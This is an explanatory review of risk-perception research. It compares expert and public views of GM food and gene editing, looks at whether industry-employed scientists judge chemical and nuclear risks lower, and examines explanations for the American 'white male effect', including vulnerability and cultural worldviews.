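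*Gene Technology in the Eyes of the Public and Experts* (Sjöberg, 2004) reports a Swedish survey with a better-defined group of experts. Sjöberg sent a long questionnaire to 1,000 randomly chosen people and received 469 replies. He sent nearly the same questions to 109 people whom informants had identified as gene-technology experts. Most of the 109 worked at universities or government institutes. Of the 65 who replied, he dropped 16 who said they were not experts, which left 49.

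Respondents rated 46 hazards from 0 (no risk) to 7 (a very large risk). The public rated the risk of GM food to people in general at 3.46 on average, while the experts rated it at 1.17. It ranked 21st among the hazards for the public and was the smallest risk for the experts. Seventy percent of the public saw at least "rather large" risks in gene technology as a whole, compared with 21% of the experts.

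Sjöberg's experts disagreed with the public about what GM food is like, whereas the experts in *Rating the Risks* described nuclear power much as lay people did. He asked about 19 characteristics, and the experts gave lower ratings than the public on every one. Some of the widest differences were on whether GM food disturbs the order of nature (5.35 for the public and 2.49 for the experts, on a seven-point scale) and whether it could have harmful effects unknown today (5.71 and 3.29). The two groups came closest to agreement on whether it was hard to understand.

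### Food, medicine and gene editing

Sjöberg also asked whether ten uses of gene technology were morally correct. The table shows the share of respondents who answered "to a large extent" or "to a certain extent" for seven of them.

| Use | Public | Experts | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modifying plants to make medicines | 61% | 98% | 37 |
| Modifying plants for food | 41% | 91% | 50 |
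| Modifying animals to make medicines | 31% | 89% | 58 |
| Modifying animals for food | 15% | 58% | 43 |
| Modifying human body cells to treat illness | 50% | 93% | 43 |
| Modifying human sex cells to treat illness | 39% | 46% | 7 |
| DNA analysis in police work | 94% | 100% | 6 |

Experts and the public were both more willing to accept genetic modification for medicine than for food. The gap between them was 13 points smaller for medicine than for food with plants, but 15 points larger with animals. The animal result differed because many experts had moral doubts about modifying animals for food, which brought their views closer to the public's. These figures measure moral judgments, so ratings of perceived risk could show a different pattern.

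The two questions about human cells covered issues that later came up in the debate over gene editing (making targeted changes to DNA). A change to body cells affects only the patient, whereas a change to sex cells passes to the patient's descendants. Experts and the public were 43 points apart on body cells but did not differ significantly on sex cells. With only 49 experts, the survey could have missed a moderate difference. But the table shows that the gap narrowed mainly because experts' acceptance fell by about half when the change became heritable, while the public's fell by only 11 points.

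Sjöberg collected these answers almost a decade before scientists developed CRISPR, the tool that made gene editing cheap and precise, and opinion may have shifted since. In a 2018 Pew survey, 72% of US adults thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth, but only 19% thought so if the aim was to make the baby more intelligent. These results suggest that public support for gene editing depends heavily on its purpose, so a single overall figure would not be very informative. Pew did not ask a comparable group of experts the same questions, so the survey cannot be used to measure the gap between experts and the public.

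### Do people see any benefit?

In *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) argued that many Europeans rejected GM food mainly because they saw no benefit in it. Experts who think GM food is safe and useful have often assumed instead that its opponents misjudge the risks. In discussion groups in ten countries, people asked why anyone needed to modify food when the shops were already full of it. They were generally positive about medical uses of genetic modification, which they expected to relieve pain and cure disease.

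The researchers tested the idea with Eurobarometer, an opinion survey of about 1,000 people in each of 17 European countries. They sorted respondents by whether they thought GM food would benefit many people and whether they thought it posed a risk to future generations.

| Group | Sees benefit? | Sees risk? | Share of sample | View of GM food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | yes | no | 14% | 81% would encourage it |
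| Trade-off | yes | yes | 18% | 52% would encourage it |
| Sceptical | no | yes | 62% | 83% opposed it |
| Uninterested | no | no | 6% | not analysed |

Support was 81% among people who saw only a benefit, 52% among those who saw both a benefit and a risk, and at most 17% among those who saw only a risk. Support was therefore at least 35 points higher when people who saw a risk also saw a benefit, and 29 points lower when people who saw a benefit also saw a risk. Benefit seems to matter somewhat more, but risk clearly matters too, and 80% of the sample perceived one, so the word "misperception" in the title is stronger than these results justify.

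As with attitudes to nuclear waste, cause and effect are hard to separate. Gaskell and colleagues discuss the "affect heuristic", Slovic's idea that people's likes and dislikes shape their beliefs about risk. Someone who finds GM food repellent may therefore conclude that it is both dangerous and useless.

The Swedish survey asked whether people would buy GM food under different conditions. Only 17% agreed that they would not hesitate to buy it if it were 20% cheaper than ordinary food, while 30% said they would buy it if it had less pesticide residue. The kind of benefit therefore makes a difference, although in both cases more people refused than agreed. Experts in the survey rated GM food as much more useful than the public did, but both groups judged it the most replaceable of 18 technologies.

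A survey of acceptance can exaggerate how much experts and the public disagree about danger. Suppose a scientist and a shopper both think that a modified tomato has a one-in-a-million chance of harming someone. The scientist wants farmers to grow it because it needs less pesticide, and the shopper sees no reason to take even that chance for another tomato. They disagree about whether farmers should grow it even though they perceive the same risk.

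### What knowledge explains

A popular explanation of the gap, which social scientists call the knowledge-deficit explanation, is that people would agree with the experts if they knew the facts. It works best for false beliefs, such as the belief that exposure to a carcinogen probably leads to cancer. In the Canadian survey, even among toxicologists, those whose judgments were less sensitive to dose tended to give higher risk ratings.

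General education, however, has little to do with risk ratings. In Sjöberg's Swedish sample, more educated people saw slightly less risk in gene technology, but the correlation was only 0.08, which accounts for less than 1% of the variance. College-educated Americans gave answers only slightly closer to those of toxicologists than other Americans did. These are rather weak tests of whether knowledge explains the gap, since people can earn a degree in history or law without learning about dose and response. But Gaskell and colleagues note that even scores on tests of scientific knowledge often correlate only weakly with attitudes to science.

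Experiments are better evidence because the researchers control who learns what. *Modifying attitudes about modified foods* (McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues, 2019) reports a five-week experiment in which people learned the science behind GM food. Their attitudes towards it became more positive, and they became more willing to eat it and saw it as less risky. Teaching can therefore change risk ratings, at least when it is specific and lasts for weeks. A leaflet or a short advertising campaign might have much less effect, and Sjöberg cites research suggesting that communication about a risk can make people more aware of it whatever the message.

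Teaching is also unlikely to resolve disagreements about what science has yet to find out. In the Swedish survey, 83% of the public agreed that nobody yet knows all the possible long-term effects of GM food. A course on genetics could explain how the modification works, but it couldn't rule out unknown effects. Only 9% agreed that if experts say GM food is safe, people should trust them.

Finucane (2000), in *Understanding Public Risk Perceptions*, a report for the Australian quarantine authorities, discussed public demands for a "no risk" policy on imports, using GM organisms as an example. Such a demand may reflect ignorance, since no country can trade without some risk, but Finucane notes that it can also be a way of saying that the present risk is too high, or come from distrust or a deep difference in values. She argued that more public outreach, or more science that ignores these differences,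 could make the conflict worse.

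## Do experts who work for industry judge risks lower?

Toxicologists as a group see less risk in chemicals than the public does, but their judgments vary partly with where they work. In surveys in the United States, Canada and Britain, toxicologists in industry tended to judge chemicals more favourably than those at universities. This kind of difference between employer groups is called an affiliation effect. Researchers have found similar differences over nuclear waste and over tests of how chemicals affect behaviour, but it is much less clear why the effect exists.

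### Toxicologists in three countries

Neil and colleagues surveyed 170 American toxicologists and found that those in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. The industry toxicologists had somewhat more confidence than the others in animal tests as a guide to human health, so they weren't simply more sceptical of the science. They had less confidence than the others only when a test showed that a chemical causes cancer.

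The Canadian and British surveys repeated both questions. The table shows how many toxicologists agreed with each statement, along with the American figures for the second.

| Statement | Survey | Industry | Academia | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's | Canada | 68% | 72% | 68% |
| | Britain | 52% | 37% | 50% |
| If a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will in humans | United States | 22% | 49% | 53% |
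| | Canada | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| | Britain | 30% | 39% | 35% |

In all three countries, industry toxicologists were the least likely to accept a positive cancer result. The gap between them and academics was 27 percentage points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. The Canadian groups had only 37 to 60 people each, so the margin of error on the 16-point gap is roughly 20 points. The British groups were larger, but the margin is still about 13 points, so neither replication is convincing on this question alone.

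The change in agreement between the two statements is better evidence. In Canada, agreement fell 26 points from the first statement to the second among industry toxicologists and 13 points among academics. In Britain, it fell 22 points among industry toxicologists and rose 2 points among academics. A general distrust of animal tests would have reduced agreement with both statements, so it can't explain this pattern.

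Industry toxicologists may trust animal tests until a result threatens a product, but a person can also consistently think a test is useful and doubt its positive results. Suppose that 10 out of 100 chemicals cause cancer in humans, and that an animal test flags 9 of those 10 but also 30 of the 90 harmless ones. The test is right about 69 of the 100 chemicals, and 60 of the 61 it clears are harmless, but only 9 of the 39 it flags cause cancer in humans. A toxicologist who believed these numbers could reasonably hold both views. This doesn't explain why such a belief would be more common in industry.

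The British survey also compared ratings of 29 hazards, and Slovic and colleagues found that academics tended to see the most risk in most of them. Academics were over 15 points more likely than industry toxicologists to choose "moderate" or "high" risk for prescription drugs, non-prescription drugs, chemical pollution at work, nuclear reactors, alcohol and suntanning. Industry toxicologists did not exceed any other group by that much on any hazard.

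Some of this could be due to gender, since women made up 38% of the academics but only 23% of the industry toxicologists, and female toxicologists generally gave higher risk ratings than male ones. However, if women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to call a hazard moderate or high, their different shares of the two groups would produce a gap of only about 3 points. Differences in the toxicologists' work are harder to dismiss as an explanation. The industry toxicologists had done more testing, the government ones more risk assessment, and the academics more research. Slovic and colleagues found similar differences in Canada and warned that they make the effect of affiliation difficult to interpret.

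### The 2009 survey and biotechnology

*Toxicologists' Opinions on Chemical Risk* (STATS, 2009) reports a much larger American survey. Researchers at George Mason University contacted 3,562 members of the Society of Toxicology, and 937 answered every question. The results are for all toxicologists together, so they do not measure the affiliation effect, but they do limit how much of the gap between experts and the public that effect could explain.

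Only 9% of the toxicologists surveyed thought that people's current exposure to bisphenol A, a chemical used to harden plastics, posed a high risk to health. Even if half of them had worked in industry and none of that half had rated the risk as high, only 18% of the others would have. Most of the toxicologists outside industry therefore must not have rated it as high either. Only 3% of all respondents rated Teflon coatings as a high risk.

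Toxicologists did not generally accept industry's account of the risks either. Among those with an opinion, 57% said that the American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, understates the risks. Larger majorities said that environmental groups overstate them, with 96% saying this of Greenpeace. The Stuart Family Foundation, a private funder, paid for the survey, which had a response rate of 32%.

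There is little evidence on whether biotechnology experts who work for industry judge risks lower. STATS found that few toxicologists considered genetically modified organisms a high risk, but that result again combines all employers. Sjöberg's Swedish survey of gene-technology experts, most of whom he approached outside industry, was too small for a useful comparison between employers. It does show that experts can see very little risk in GM food without working for a company that sells it.

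### Scientists and nuclear waste

The effect of an expert's employer is easily confused with the effect of their discipline. Suppose life scientists rate a hazard at 6 on average and physicists rate it at 4, wherever they work. If 60% of the scientists at universities are life scientists, compared with 20% at private laboratories, the average rating will be 5.2 at universities and 4.4 at the laboratories. The employer would seem to affect the ratings even though it had no effect.

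*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) examined both influences among 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also saw more environmental risk overall, wanted stricter environmental management, and strongly opposed imposing risks on people without their consent.

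Scientists' views of risk still differed by employer after allowing for their field of research. Scientists at universities and in state or local government tended to see greater risks in nuclear energy and waste than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or for private research laboratories. The differences were statistically significant, but in a sample of this size even fairly small differences can be. If 1,011 people are split into two equal groups, a gap of about 6 percentage points is enough.

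*Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, 1991) seems to describe the same sample, because the numbers match exactly. The researchers sent questionnaires to members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in two states, and 570 replied in Colorado (67%) and 441 in New Mexico (75%). These response rates were far higher than those of the toxicology surveys. Sandia National Laboratories, a federal nuclear laboratory, paid for the work. Both states had large federal nuclear facilities and long-running political conflicts over nuclear waste, so scientists there may have been more divided than scientists elsewhere.

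The federal government was on the opposite side from state and local governments, which is hard to explain if only private profit matters. The federal government produced much of the waste in these states and needed somewhere to put it, while state and local governments had to answer to the people who would live near it. Among toxicologists, government scientists were closer to academics on whether a positive cancer test applies to humans. Both results may arise because an employer's stake in the particular hazard matters more than whether the employer is public or private.

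### Testing chemicals for effects on behaviour

The largest recent differences come from a survey about how regulators should test chemicals. Standard wildlife tests measure growth, reproduction and death. Some scientists want regulators to consider behaviour as well, such as whether a fish exposed to traces of an antidepressant becomes bolder around predators. *Perceptions about the use of behavioral (eco)toxicology to protect human health* (2025) reports the survey, which Ford, Ågerstrand and colleagues conducted in 2023 among members of 18 scientific societies. Replies came from 166 scientists in 27 countries, about half of them in the United States. Of the 166, 79 worked in academia, 34 in government, and 46 in industry or consultancy.

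| Share who agreed | Academia | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminants can affect the behaviour of wildlife | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Contaminants are affecting the behaviour of wildlife | 91% | 77% | 52% |
| We understand the risks contaminants pose to wildlife and human behaviour | 29% | 21% | 7% |
| Behavioural experiments are reliable | 76% | 68% | 30% |
| Regulators should consider behavioural results | 80% | 91% | 30% |
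| Behavioural tests would add costs for regulators and industry | 70% | 79% | 87% |

Nearly everyone agreed that pollution can change how animals behave. Industry scientists were far less willing to say that it is doing so now, but only one of the 46 denied it, and the others who didn't agree were neutral or said they did not know. Industry scientists were also the least likely to think that the risks are well understood. Only 33% of them disagreed that regulators should consider behavioural results, and 37% were neutral. The disagreement is therefore more about how much evidence regulators need before they act than about whether these chemicals are safe.

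(Ford and colleagues write that academics and government scientists did not differ significantly on any question. Their own table has an exception, which is whether contaminants are now affecting wildlife.)

Experience explains some of the 45-point gap between academia and industry. Of the scientists who had worked with behavioural tests, 76% called them reliable, compared with 42% of those who had not, and 67% of academics had such experience, compared with 40% in industry. But multiplying the 27-point difference in experience by the 34-point difference in opinion gives a gap of only about 9 points. The survey recruited by open invitation, so people with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

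Industry scientists gave scientific reasons for their doubts. Several said that results vary too much between laboratories, or that nobody has shown how a change in behaviour affects the size of an animal population. A review of 814 studies of anxiety in mice, cited by Ford and colleagues, gives some independent support to their concern about reliability. It concluded that only two of 17 common test protocols reliably detected the effects of anti-anxiety drugs. But drug companies use behavioural tests to develop medicines, so industry evidently does not consider them worthless.

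Companies also have money at stake. Regulators usually base the permitted level of a chemical on the most sensitive effect in the reliable data. If a chemical reduces reproduction in fish at 10 micrograms per litre but alters their behaviour at 1, accepting the behavioural result could make the limit ten times as strict. Alex Ford, who led the research, blamed this kind of concern in the University of Portsmouth's *New research exposes divide between industry scientists and academic scientists* (2025) and said that protective data should take priority over "profit margins". He may be right, but most academics and government scientists also expected extra costs, and scientists can agree that a test costs money without opposing it for that reason.

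### Four explanations

Four different processes could produce an affiliation effect. The table gives an example of data that would support each one.

| Explanation | Supporting data |
|---|---|
| People who already see little risk choose industry jobs | Students who later join industry give lower ratings before their first job |
| Employers' interests shape judgment | Scientists' ratings of a product fall after they join a company that sells it, but their ratings of other hazards stay the same |
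| Colleagues shape judgment | New employees move towards their team's views, even on hazards in which the employer has no stake |
| Industry scientists know things that others do not | The gap shrinks when academics see the same data, and industry scientists' predictions prove more accurate |

All the surveys described above are cross-sectional, with each person questioned only once, so they can't show whether experts' views differed before they were hired or changed afterwards. Suppose 30% of industry toxicologists and 50% of academics call a chemical dangerous. The two groups may already have differed by 20 points when they left university, or both may have begun at 50% and a fifth of the industry group changed their minds after they were hired. To tell these apart, researchers would have to follow the same people from their training into their jobs, and preferably through a change of employer.

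Still, selection is plausible because toxicologists seem to differ in how much risk they see in general. In the Canadian survey, those who rated one hazard high tended to rate others high, and even ratings of nuclear power and street drugs correlated at 0.32. If people with a relaxed view of risk are more comfortable in industry, industry toxicologists should give lower ratings even to hazards unrelated to their work. The British results for alcohol and suntanning fit this well. Selection by politics looks less likely, since Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that ideology was not an important predictor of perceived nuclear waste risk among scientists, although it was among state legislators.

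An employer's interests could influence experts' judgment without anyone lying. A toxicologist whose company makes a chemical has more reason to look hard for flaws in a study that finds it causes cancer than in one that clears it, and the flaws she finds may be real. Slovic's article *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that values influence scientists' views particularly when they are working at the limits of their expertise. Predicting human cancer from rodent studies is one such limit, and industry toxicologists stand out on that question. The split between federal and local scientists over nuclear waste also fits this explanation. The suntanning result does not, because few chemical companies gain if people think suntanning is safe.

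The influence of colleagues could explain the judgments about suntanning, but it is hard to distinguish from selection, because a company that attracts people with similar views also surrounds each new employee with them. To separate the two, it would help to know what employees thought when they arrived, how their views changed over the years, and whether those in mixed teams changed less. Colleagues could have the same influence in a university department.

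Industry scientists may also have better information. A company can hold unpublished test results, or know how little of a chemical escapes during manufacture. In Canada, industry toxicologists had more experience of product testing and of work with humans, while academics had less experience of risk assessment. But when the British toxicologists judged the four rodent studies of "Chemical B", those with more years of experimental work tended to see stronger evidence that it caused cancer (a correlation of 0.19). The correlation is weak, and years of laboratory work are a crude measure of knowledge.

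The Chemical B exercise gave everyone the same data. In the Canadian survey, four characteristics predicted how strong a toxicologist thought the evidence was, including being female and seeing a high risk in nuclear power plants, but employer was not one of them. That might mean the affiliation effect fades when people have the same information, as the fourth explanation predicts. With 150 respondents, however, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. The link with nuclear power also suggests that general attitudes to risk influence how toxicologists interpret the same results, which fits selection better.

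Several of these explanations probably apply at once. Someone who worries little about chemicals may choose an industry job, learn things there that reassure her, and then have career and social reasons not to reconsider.

### The interests of academics and regulators

Academics have interests too, so their judgments are not a neutral standard for assessing those of industry experts. A researcher who studies a hazard may find it easier to win grants and publish if the hazard seems serious. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that scientists who study behaviour may be biased in favour of their own field, and such scientists were most common in academia. If regulators began to require behavioural tests, demand for these researchers' skills would probably rise.

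Regulators have a different incentive. Victims and the press will know to blame an agency if it approves a chemical that later injures people, but if it bans a harmless one, companies and customers may never notice what they lost. In the 2009 survey, 41% of toxicologists with an opinion thought the US Environmental Protection Agency overstates chemical risks and 19% thought it understates them. An agency can also have a reason to play down a risk, for example when it must find a site for nuclear waste.

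A 20-point gap between industry and academic scientists could mean that industry scientists underestimate a risk, that academics overestimate it, or both. Finding out which requires evidence about the hazard, such as later data on how many people became ill.

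## What is the white male effect, and what explains it?

White men in the United States rate risks lower, on average, than white women, nonwhite men and nonwhite women do. Researchers call this the white male effect, and two national surveys in the 1990s found it for almost every hazard they covered. Feelings of vulnerability and injustice seem to account for about half of the difference between white and nonwhite Americans, but for little of the difference between men and women. Worldviews (general attitudes to how society should be organised) help explain both differences, but the evidence for the best-known theory of how they do so is weaker than originally claimed.

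### Two national surveys

*Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) reported the first survey, conducted by telephone in the winter of 1992–93. In it, 1,275 white and 214 nonwhite people rated the risk that each of 25 hazards posed to the American public, from 1 (almost no risk) to 4 (high risk). The hazards included technologies such as nuclear power, habits such as smoking, and environmental conditions such as ozone depletion.

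Across all 25 hazards, the average rating was about 2.8 for white men, 3.1 for both white women and nonwhite men, and 3.3 for nonwhite women. White men gave significantly lower ratings than white women and nonwhite women on every hazard, and lower ratings than nonwhite men on 20 of them. They were especially unlikely to see a high risk in suntanning, stress, nuclear waste and nuclear power plants. They differed least from everyone else on medical X-rays and computer screens.

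Education, income, age and political orientation did not explain the difference. Being a white man correlated at 0.33 with low ratings, equivalent to about 11% of the variance. The relationship was almost as strong (0.31) after the researchers controlled for these and a few other characteristics.

Flynn and colleagues emphasised that nonwhite men and women gave similar ratings and differed significantly only on stress. But the survey included only 97 nonwhite men and 117 nonwhite women, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Their average ratings differed by about 0.2, not much less than the difference of about 0.3 between white men and white women.

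The second survey, in 1997–98, recruited extra Black, Hispanic and Asian respondents. *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (2000), by Melissa Finucane and colleagues, found that white men again differed from other groups, but that the pattern was "more complex than originally thought". Bennett's *Risky Business* reports that the 1,204 participants rated the risk from 13 hazards to themselves and their families and from 27 hazards to the public. Women gave higher ratings than men, and nonwhite people gave higher ratings than white people, for all of the personal hazards and nearly all of the public ones.

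*Discrimination, Vulnerability, and Justice in the Face of Risk* (Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic, 2004) reports results for 19 hazards from the same survey. White men gave the lowest risk ratings for all but motor vehicles, which nonwhite men rated about as low. Nonwhite women gave significantly higher ratings than nonwhite men on 10 hazards and than white women on 11. Under a stricter statistical test, these numbers fell to 2 and 8, so the difference between nonwhite women and nonwhite men is less certain than the difference between nonwhite women and white women.

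Asian Americans did not fit the simple pattern. Black and Hispanic women gave higher ratings than the men in their own groups on 13 of the 19 hazards, but Asian women did so on only five. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2005), in *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, note that Asian men in this survey resembled white men on certain risks. They also cite a 2003 study by Palmer in which Taiwanese-American men rated health and technology risks about as low as white men did. The first national survey included only 15 Asian respondents and the second only 101, too few to show reliably how Asian men and women differ. Still, if Palmer's result is typical, the "white male" pattern is not limited to white men.

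### The men who saw the least risk

Researchers often attribute most of the effect to about 30% of white men, who judge risks to be extremely low. The manuscript of the 1994 paper gives a larger group, 246 of the 616 white men, or 40%. The equivalent figure in the second survey was 48%.

The researchers found this group by removing white men from the sample, starting with the one who gave the lowest ratings, until the average of those who remained matched everyone else's. This procedure will always produce a low-risk group if white men have a lower average, even if no distinct group exists. For example, suppose ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the whole curve is 0.3 lower for white men than for everyone else. Removing the lowest 37% of white men would then make the averages match. That is close to the actual 40%, so the result is compatible with a modest difference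 across all white men.

There is slightly better evidence that low ratings were concentrated in a subset of white men. White men made up more than two-thirds of the quarter of respondents with the lowest ratings, compared with about 60% in the example. But 124 women and nonwhite men also scored below the highest-scoring man in the low-risk group, so the outlook was not unique to white men.

The table compares the low-risk white men with all other respondents in each survey, including the other white men.

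| Characteristic | Low-risk white men, 1992–93 | Others, 1992–93 | Low-risk white men, 1997–98 | Others, 1997–98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a college degree | 43% | 26% | 46% | 27% |
| Higher household income (over $50,000 in the first survey, $45,000 in the second) | 32% | 21% | 58% | 33% |
| Politically conservative | 48% | 33% | 45% | 34% |
| Disagrees that the world needs a more equal distribution of wealth | 43% | 31% | 54% | 24% |
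| Disagrees that local people should be able to close a badly run nuclear plant | 50% | 25% | 47% | 15% |

On average, the low-risk men were richer, better educated and more conservative than other people, but most had no degree and did not call themselves conservative. They differed most from others over who should make decisions. In the first survey, 63% of them trusted the experts and engineers who build, run and regulate nuclear plants, compared with 40% of the others, and 48% trusted government and industry to manage technological risks, compared with 31% of the others.

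Satterfield and colleagues report that, in Finucane's analysis of the second survey, white men accepted imposing small risks on society but had only qualified trust in the institutions that manage risks. They also preferred, more than other people did, to control risks themselves. A man who believes he can look after himself may rate risks as low even if he has little confidence in the authorities, so trust is probably only part of the explanation.

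### Biology

Flynn and colleagues argued that biology is unlikely to explain the effect, because a biological difference between men and women should appear among nonwhite people too. The same argument counts against the idea that women worry more because they give birth and care for children. But the argument depends on nonwhite men and women rating risks similarly, which is the least secure finding of the first survey.

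The psychologist Margo Wilson told Bennett in an interview that the researchers had misrepresented what a biological explanation would look like. She and Martin Daly had proposed that young, single men may have evolved to ignore certain dangers because daring attracts mates. This theory makes no prediction about nuclear power, which is too recent to have affected human evolution. She also argued that cultural differences between groups can hide a biological difference between the sexes, so researchers should compare men and women from closely matched backgrounds.

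Wilson's theory may apply to some of the personal risks in the surveys, such as street drugs and having several sexual partners. But it is a poor explanation for the effect as a whole, because some of the largest differences concerned nuclear technology. The white men who rated risks low also did not differ in age from other respondents, and they should have been younger if a theory about young men explained their ratings.

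### Vulnerability and power

Flynn and colleagues suggested that white men may rate risks lower because they are often the people who develop, run and profit from risky technologies. Women and nonwhite men may rate risks higher because they have less power and are more exposed to harm. In the first survey, 45% of white respondents said there were serious environmental health problems where they lived, compared with about 65% of nonwhite respondents.

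Satterfield and colleagues tested this idea with two sets of questions from the second survey. One set measured vulnerability through six questions about discrimination, health, medical care, economic prospects and people's control over their own lives. About half of nonwhite men and women said they often felt discriminated against, compared with 18% of white men and 21% of white women. The other set measured belief in environmental injustice, for instance whether respondents thought minority communities have to accept more pollution for economic reasons.

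People who scored high on both measures rated every hazard as riskier than people who scored low on both. On 13 of the 19 hazards, the difference was at least 0.6 on the four-point scale, about twice the average gap between white men and white women in the first survey.

The researchers then checked how well race and gender predicted risk ratings before and after controlling for the two measures. The table gives standardised coefficients without their signs, so a larger number means a stronger relationship.

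| Predictor | Race and gender only | With vulnerability and injustice |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Race | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Vulnerability | – | 0.27 |
| Belief in environmental injustice | – | 0.18 |

The relationship with race weakened by more than half, but the one with gender hardly changed. This makes sense, because white women reported only slightly more discrimination than white men did. These questions mostly don't explain why white women rate risks higher than white men do.

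Vulnerability may also explain less of the racial difference than the table implies. One of the six questions asked whether people had little control over risks to their health, which is close to asking how much risk they perceive. And pessimistic people may report both more vulnerability and more danger.

Among people who scored high on both measures, white men gave about the same ratings as everyone else. Satterfield and colleagues called this result suggestive because it came from only 34 white men. Those men also held strong views about environmental injustice, so they may have differed from other white men in their politics as much as in their experience of vulnerability.

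Studies of polluted places have had mixed results. Greenberg and Schneider, cited by Satterfield and colleagues, found no gender difference in neighbourhoods with several serious hazards, where men apparently worried as much as women. But Marshall, Picou and Formichella (2003), in *Environmental Risk Perceptions And The White Male Effect*, found that white men were more accepting of environmental risks than other people even in heavily industrial counties on the Gulf of Mexico. The two results may be compatible, because a polluted county contains many fairly clean neighbourhoods.

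### Sweden and Canada

If inequality causes the white male effect, the effect should be weaker in more equal countries. Olofsson and Rashid (2011), in *The White (Male) Effect and Risk Perception*, looked for it in a 2005 national survey of 1,472 people in Sweden. They chose Sweden because men and women there are comparatively equal. The survey showed no significant difference between men and women in perceived risk, but people with foreign backgrounds perceived higher risks than native Swedes. Olofsson and Rashid attributed this to discrimination and proposed renaming the effect the "societal inequality effect".

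The Swedish survey was large enough to detect a gender difference even a third the size of the American one, so a small sample is unlikely to explain its result. However, an overall average can hide differences in opposite directions. In Swedish surveys from 2005 and 2008, men rated known and dreaded risks lower than women did, but rated risks that people can control higher. Sweden also differs from the United States in many ways besides gender equality, and comparing two countries cannot show which of these differences matters.

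The gender difference also appears outside the United States. In a Canadian survey that Flynn and colleagues cite, women gave higher risk ratings than men to all 38 hazards except heart pacemakers.

The Swedish philosopher Nils-Eric Sahlin told Bennett that if power explains the effect, another group that came to control most of society's risks should start to give the lowest risk ratings. The main American surveys date from 1992 to 2004, which is too short a period to test this prediction. They are also too old to show how large the effect is today.

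### Identity-protective cognition

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) proposed in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* that people dismiss claims of danger when accepting them would threaten their own group's standing. Suppose a factory owner's friends respect him for building up his business. If he accepts that his industry poisons people, he must also accept that the work they admire him for does harm. He therefore has a reason to look for faults in the evidence, and he may do so without noticing.

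The theory builds on the work of Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky, who classified worldviews along two dimensions. Hierarchical people think rank, gender or family should help determine a person's role and rewards, while egalitarians do not. Individualists expect people to look after themselves, while communitarians expect them to depend on one another. According to the theory, white men who are both hierarchical and individualist have the most to lose if society condemns industry or guns.

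Kahan and colleagues interviewed 1,844 Americans by telephone in 2004, including an extra sample of Black respondents. They measured worldviews with 32 statements, such as "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country", and divided people at the middle of each dimension. Among white men, 49% were hierarchical individualists, compared with 31% of white women, 11% of Black women and 8% of Black men.

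Respondents then answered questions about the environment, guns and abortion. The table shows average scores from the 2005 draft of the paper, which Kahan and colleagues revised substantially before publication. Higher scores mean people saw more danger.

| Group | Environment | Guns | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men, hierarchical individualist | 2.61 | 2.05 | 2.55 |
| White women, hierarchical individualist | 2.90 | 2.42 | 2.88 |
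| White men, egalitarian communitarian | 3.23 | 3.05 | 2.32 |
| White women, egalitarian communitarian | 3.35 | 3.06 | 2.23 |
| Black men, egalitarian communitarian | 3.38 | 2.73 | 2.63 |
| Black women, egalitarian communitarian | 3.34 | 2.80 | 2.83 |

Worldview clearly matters. On environmental risks, the two groups of white men in the table differ by 0.62, about twice the overall gap between white men and white women. Adding worldviews to a model that already included politics and demographics raised the share of variance explained from 21% to 27% for the environment, from 27% to 40% for guns, and from 18% to 21% for abortion.

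Abortion was a good test because the theory predicts a different pattern for it. Kahan and colleagues argued that hierarchical women gain respect as mothers and see the availability of abortion as a sign that society values careers more. These women should therefore be the most willing to believe that abortion is dangerous, and among white respondents they were. White men with the same worldview saw less danger in abortion than these women did, but more than egalitarian white men did, so hierarchical men do not dismiss every risk.

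### Problems with the theory

Kahan and colleagues concluded in 2007 that "gender and race per se did not influence risk perception". In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, Kahan went further and wrote that there is no white male effect, only a "white male hierarch individualist effect". The figures in the draft do not support such strong statements.

White men and white women hold different worldviews, but this accounts for only a small part of the gap in their ratings of environmental risk. White men's average score was 2.83 and white women's was 3.13. If white men had the same mix of worldviews as white women, and men in each worldview group kept their current average, the men's average would rise only to about 2.92, so most of the gap is between white men and white women who share a worldview.

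The theory attributes that remaining gap to the different roles that hierarchical men and women have to defend. It predicts no gender gap among egalitarians, whose roles don't differ in this way. But egalitarian individualist white men scored 3.10 on environmental risk and the corresponding women scored 3.28. This difference was statistically significant, though smaller than the one among hierarchical people, as the theory would suggest.

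The draft seems to show otherwise because its final test for environmental risks excludes hierarchical white men and compares the remaining men with all women. Many of those women are hierarchical, and their low risk ratings bring down the women's average, so it is not surprising that the two groups look alike.

Race also mattered among people with the same worldview. Black egalitarian communitarians saw less danger in guns than white ones did, and more in abortion. Kahan and colleagues did not expect the abortion result. Being Black still predicted higher ratings of abortion's danger after they controlled for worldview.

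The statistician Gelman (2005), in *the white male*, raised a different objection, that the draft's questions may measure politics as much as perceived risk. The only question about abortion was whether women who get abortions put their health in danger. Opponents of abortion might agree because they disapprove of the way of life they associate with it, whatever they think of the medical risk. Gelman did not consider this a devastating criticism, and he found it plausible that values influence perceived risk.

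His objection applies even more to guns. The gun scale included two questions about people's general attitude to gun control, and the worldview scales included political statements about equality and the role of government. Some of the strong relationship between these scales is therefore a relationship between two sets of political opinions. This is less of a problem for the environmental scale, which measured how serious people thought the risks of nuclear power, global warming and pollution were.

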